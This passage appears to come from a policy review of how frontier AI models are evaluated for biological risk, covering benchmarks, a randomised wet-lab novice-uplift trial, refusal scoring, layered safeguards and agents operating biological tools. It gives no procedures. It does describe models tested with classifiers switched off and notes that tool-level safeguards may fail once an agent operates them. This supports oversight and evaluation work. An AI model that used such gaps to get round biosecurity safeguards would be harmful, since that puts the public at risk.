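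Their own scheme divides nine categories into 27 elements and 117 tasks. The participants wrote 2,991 questions, of which 1,361 passed review. The researchers withheld the list of tasks because it might serve as a plan for an attack. The Forum faces the same difficulty with threat models, since a more precise scheme is more useful to evaluators but also more dangerous to publish.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, also object that tests using harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents may misjudge what a model knows about the real ones. The brief does not address this problem. They also object that benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, not whether they provide uplift. The Forum had already made this distinction by treating controlled studies as a separate method.

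To estimate uplift with a benchmark, the researchers kept only prompts that ordinary searching could not easily answer and treated a good answer as a sign of uplift. This filter is sensible, but nobody in their pilot attempted a task with and without the model, so the test is still a benchmark in the Forum's terms and only estimates uplift.

In the pilot, the researchers gave 1,010 prompts to an open-source model that they do not name. The model refused about 8% of them, although the researchers had tried to reduce refusals. Fifteen experts rated the answers on criteria including accuracy, completeness and danger. The share of worrying answers depended heavily on how the researchers combined these ratings. At the stricter of two thresholds, 47.6% of answers counted as worrying when an answer had to be either dangerous or both accurate and complete, but only 10.0% did when it had to be all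 three. The researchers' grading scheme assigns a C to the first figure and an A to the second.

They concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk. However, the overall share of 47.6% needs checking, because it is inconsistent with the paper's breakdown, which gives more than 75% for each of the nine categories.

### Why results remain hard to compare

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can do so. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, finds that these rules leave providers considerable discretion. Biological evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. This problem had prompted the brief almost two years earlier,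 and European regulators still faced it. One of the report's priorities is a standard format for reporting uplift.

SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations in a consortium with GovAI and Nemesys Insights. Organisations that criticised existing tests and reports, including GovAI, are helping to build the replacements, so they have an interest in that criticism being accepted. The Forum's own documents nevertheless support it.

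The Frontier Model Forum's thresholds brief shows that in May 2025 OpenAI measured a model's help against a baseline of the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's baseline was the online resources of 2023. Suppose half of a group of novices complete a task with a model, and 20% would have done so with the 2021 tools and 30% with the 2023 resources. The uplift would be 30 percentage points by OpenAI's baseline and 20 by Anthropic's. The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question.

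Developers also keep adding tests that others cannot run independently. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so another developer would need OpenAI's cooperation to repeat it.

A regulator can use the Forum's vocabulary to tell whether two companies both ran controlled studies, or whether one ran a study and the other only a benchmark. To find out which model helps people more, the regulator would also need both companies to set the same tasks, recruit participants of similar skill and use the same baseline.

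## How human trials, newer benchmarks and AI agents tested the categories in 2026

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with biology, and both used models from mid-2025. In one, novices with AI were several times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In the other, AI made no clear difference to how many novices completed a series of laboratory tasks. Both are controlled studies under the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy.

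### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The researchers set goals but gave no procedures, so participants had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

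The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

This appears to be the large wet-lab experiment that the Frontier Model Forum said in June 2025 it was funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. Hong and colleagues list both as funders, along with the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and their design matches the announcement except that the Forum had described a single AI model. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the study. These companies had an interest in a reassuring result, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers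 registered their main measure before participants began work.

### What the trial can rule out

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that interval runs from about 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it.

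Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result if a model doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If a model tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%. The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect it was designed to detect, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

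The researchers combined all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in a Bayesian model that uses the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that it helped at all. These are reasonable best guesses, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the estimates are for a single task. For the core sequence, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

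The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells. In that task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), even without a correction for the number of tasks tested. OpenAI had applied a strict correction of this kind in 2024.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, although Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17. Either count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps follow one another and involve the same people, so a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead.

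Most experts had expected a bigger effect. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% without AI and 40% with it. After learning the results, 65 people answered a second survey about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even those surprised by the results mostly treated them as modest evidence about this risk.

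### The computer-based study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label that interval as one for an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure:

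odds = p / (1 − p)

An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.053, and 17% to odds of about 0.205. The ratio between them is 3.9, close to the published figure allowing for rounding. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

One of the eight was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions illustrated with photographs and microscope images. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

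The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them needs some care. The written and multiple-choice results also come from only ten novices, who alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 novices did the coding and multi-step computer tasks, usually one each.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight benchmarks, a long design exercise in which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

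### Why knowledge did not carry over to the laboratory

The obvious explanation for the gap is that AI supplies knowledge, while laboratory work also takes manual skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small wet-lab pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), they argue that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Some of Active Site's data also fit this explanation. Both groups in its trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it.

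But the results across tasks don't fit this explanation well. More than half of the novices grew cells with only the internet, even though this task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%), which starts with a choice that people can make entirely at a computer, where AI should have been most useful.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated this with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection before joining them. In the trial's original data, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested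 several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people in the group used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate for the hands-on part at 41%.

The 41% may be somewhat too high, since people who made the right choices at the computer may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis shows that much of the failure happened before manual skill mattered, and that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, and the 2025 result is a poor guide to what current models would do.

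The results also depended on how well novices could use AI. In the computer-based study, models working alone often beat novices who had access to models. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. More training might have helped, but people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

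In a post for the research organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers explains that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's ability and people's ability to use it. A trial can therefore understate the danger from a practised user, and a benchmark can overstate the help a beginner would get. No study has yet measured separately how much of the gap came from bad advice, from poor use of the models and from lack of physical skill.

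### Where the two studies fit in the taxonomy

Active Site's trial fits the Forum's definition of a controlled study almost exactly. The computer-based study also had comparison groups, but its tasks came from benchmarks, so it could be labeled both a controlled study and a benchmark. Neither label shows whether the work took place on a computer or in a wet lab, which mattered a great deal for the result.

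The trial's domain is harder to name, but the closest is the build stage of hazardous biological knowledge. The participants worked with harmless materials, and the researchers scored what people made rather than a model's knowledge. The tasks covered only part of the build stage, because participants did the steps separately and did not have to combine them into one project. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test acquisition. The label "controlled study, hazardous knowledge, build" alone could easily lead a reader to think the trial had tested much more than it did.

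Trials also take too long to run for every new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and according to METR, developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Active Site proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on each model still predict what people can do. This would give the Forum's methods different purposes, which the taxonomy does not do. The plan would work only where a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights are already public.

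### What benchmarks can still measure

Once models outscore human experts on a benchmark, developers can no longer point to a low score as evidence of safety, but the benchmark can still separate one model from another until models answer nearly everything correctly. The Virology Capabilities Test is now at this stage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on it, according to SecureBio, which is almost three times the expert average but leaves room to improve.

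RAND researchers looked at the second problem across many tasks. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each test-taker. In a common version of the theory, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

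Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 and a new model raises ability from 2 to 3. On an easy question with difficulty −2, the chance of success rises from 98.2% to 99.3%, a change that few tests could detect. On a hard question with difficulty 3, it rises from 27% to 50%.

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are now of the first kind and give evaluators little information. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, including ones that researchers believe matter for real-world risk. An average over all tasks would therefore understate progress on the tasks that may matter most. The Forum's labels don't show which kind of question an evaluation relies on. Ellison and colleagues also use a taxonomy to interpret their results, but their summary doesn't connect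 it to the Forum's.

### Safeguards in layers

The Forum's 2024 brief distinguishes tests run before mitigations are added from tests run after. Evaluators now need more than these two settings because developers protect models in layers. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also use classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

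In its December 2026 assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested versions of the model with both safeguard layers active, with the classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards. On one hazardous computer task, the version with no safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with full safeguards refused every request.

With only the classifiers off, the early version refused 2.1% of the requests, while earlier OpenAI models in the same setting had refused them all. A test with full safeguards could not have revealed this because the classifiers blocked every request, so a simple before-and-after comparison isn't enough. The model's own refusals still matter because a developer may switch classifiers off for trusted users, and classifiers can fail.

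Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. SecureBio leaves them out of its knowledge scores, while Zhang and colleagues counted them as zero when they tested models alone on the long design exercise. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the others right, it scores 60% by the first rule and 30% by the second. Leaving refusals out gives a score closer to what the model knows, while counting them as zero gives one closer to what an ordinary user would get. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more, even though ability is generally rising.

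Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of BioTIER, a benchmark of 542 requests that experts sorted by risk. It measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse for general users and how often it answers harmless ones. Between runs, the rate of correct refusals rose from 46% to 74% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For xAI's Grok 4.7, it fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of the harmless requests to 56.7% within a week, while still refusing nearly all the dangerous ones.

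SecureBio attributes the recent changes in Grok and Claude to blocks outside the models, so a developer can change the test result without releasing a new model. A refusal score in a model report reflects the safeguards in place around the time of release. In its general taxonomy, the Forum had recommended testing again after safeguards change, but outsiders may not know about a change unless they keep testing.

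### Agents that use biological tools

AI agents may avoid some of the difficulties that held novices back. In a physical test for *ABC-Bench*, a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The researchers ran the instructions and showed the model any error messages, and it fixed each error in one try. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

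Three successes are a small sample. A system with a 37% success rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding three times in a row. The result shows that a model with the right equipment can remove some of the need for skilled hands. It does not show that a robot beats a novice, because the task was narrower than the one in Active Site's trial. In the Forum's taxonomy, this test belongs under automated processes.

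The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools addressed a related problem with testing the two separately. A specialised tool may be powerful but hard to use, because someone has to choose it, prepare the data, interpret the output and pass it to the next tool. A general-purpose agent may be able to do all this but lack the tool's specialised ability. Tested separately, the agent looks weak at design and the tool looks too difficult for most people, but together they might complete work that neither could do alone.

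RAND tested whether seven agents could select suitable biological tools, then studied how the agents used two of those tools. According to the Forum's brief, such tests show that agents can already do some of the initial work of choosing and operating tools. The Forum also wants evaluators to check whether agents can rebuild restricted tools from published information. SecureBio tests a similar ability by asking agents to reproduce published biological AI models from the papers describing them. GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across these tasks and in some cases did better than the published results.

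The 2024 category of automated processes already covers much of this, since an agent that chooses and runs a tool is carrying out biological work. But the category doesn't call for measuring what the combination adds. Suppose an agent alone completes 10% of a set of tasks, a tool run by a fixed program completes 20%, and the two together complete 60%. An evaluator would need all three results to see how much the combination adds. The Forum's controlled studies compare people with and without a model, but the taxonomy has no equivalent for an agent with and without a tool.

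The July brief cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough when an agent operates them, so a tool that passes a safeguard test on its own may still be unsafe in a larger system. The brief also treats loss of control, where agents act with little human involvement, as a separate concern from expert and non-expert attackers. The Forum lists developing reliable ways to test agents and tools together as future work.
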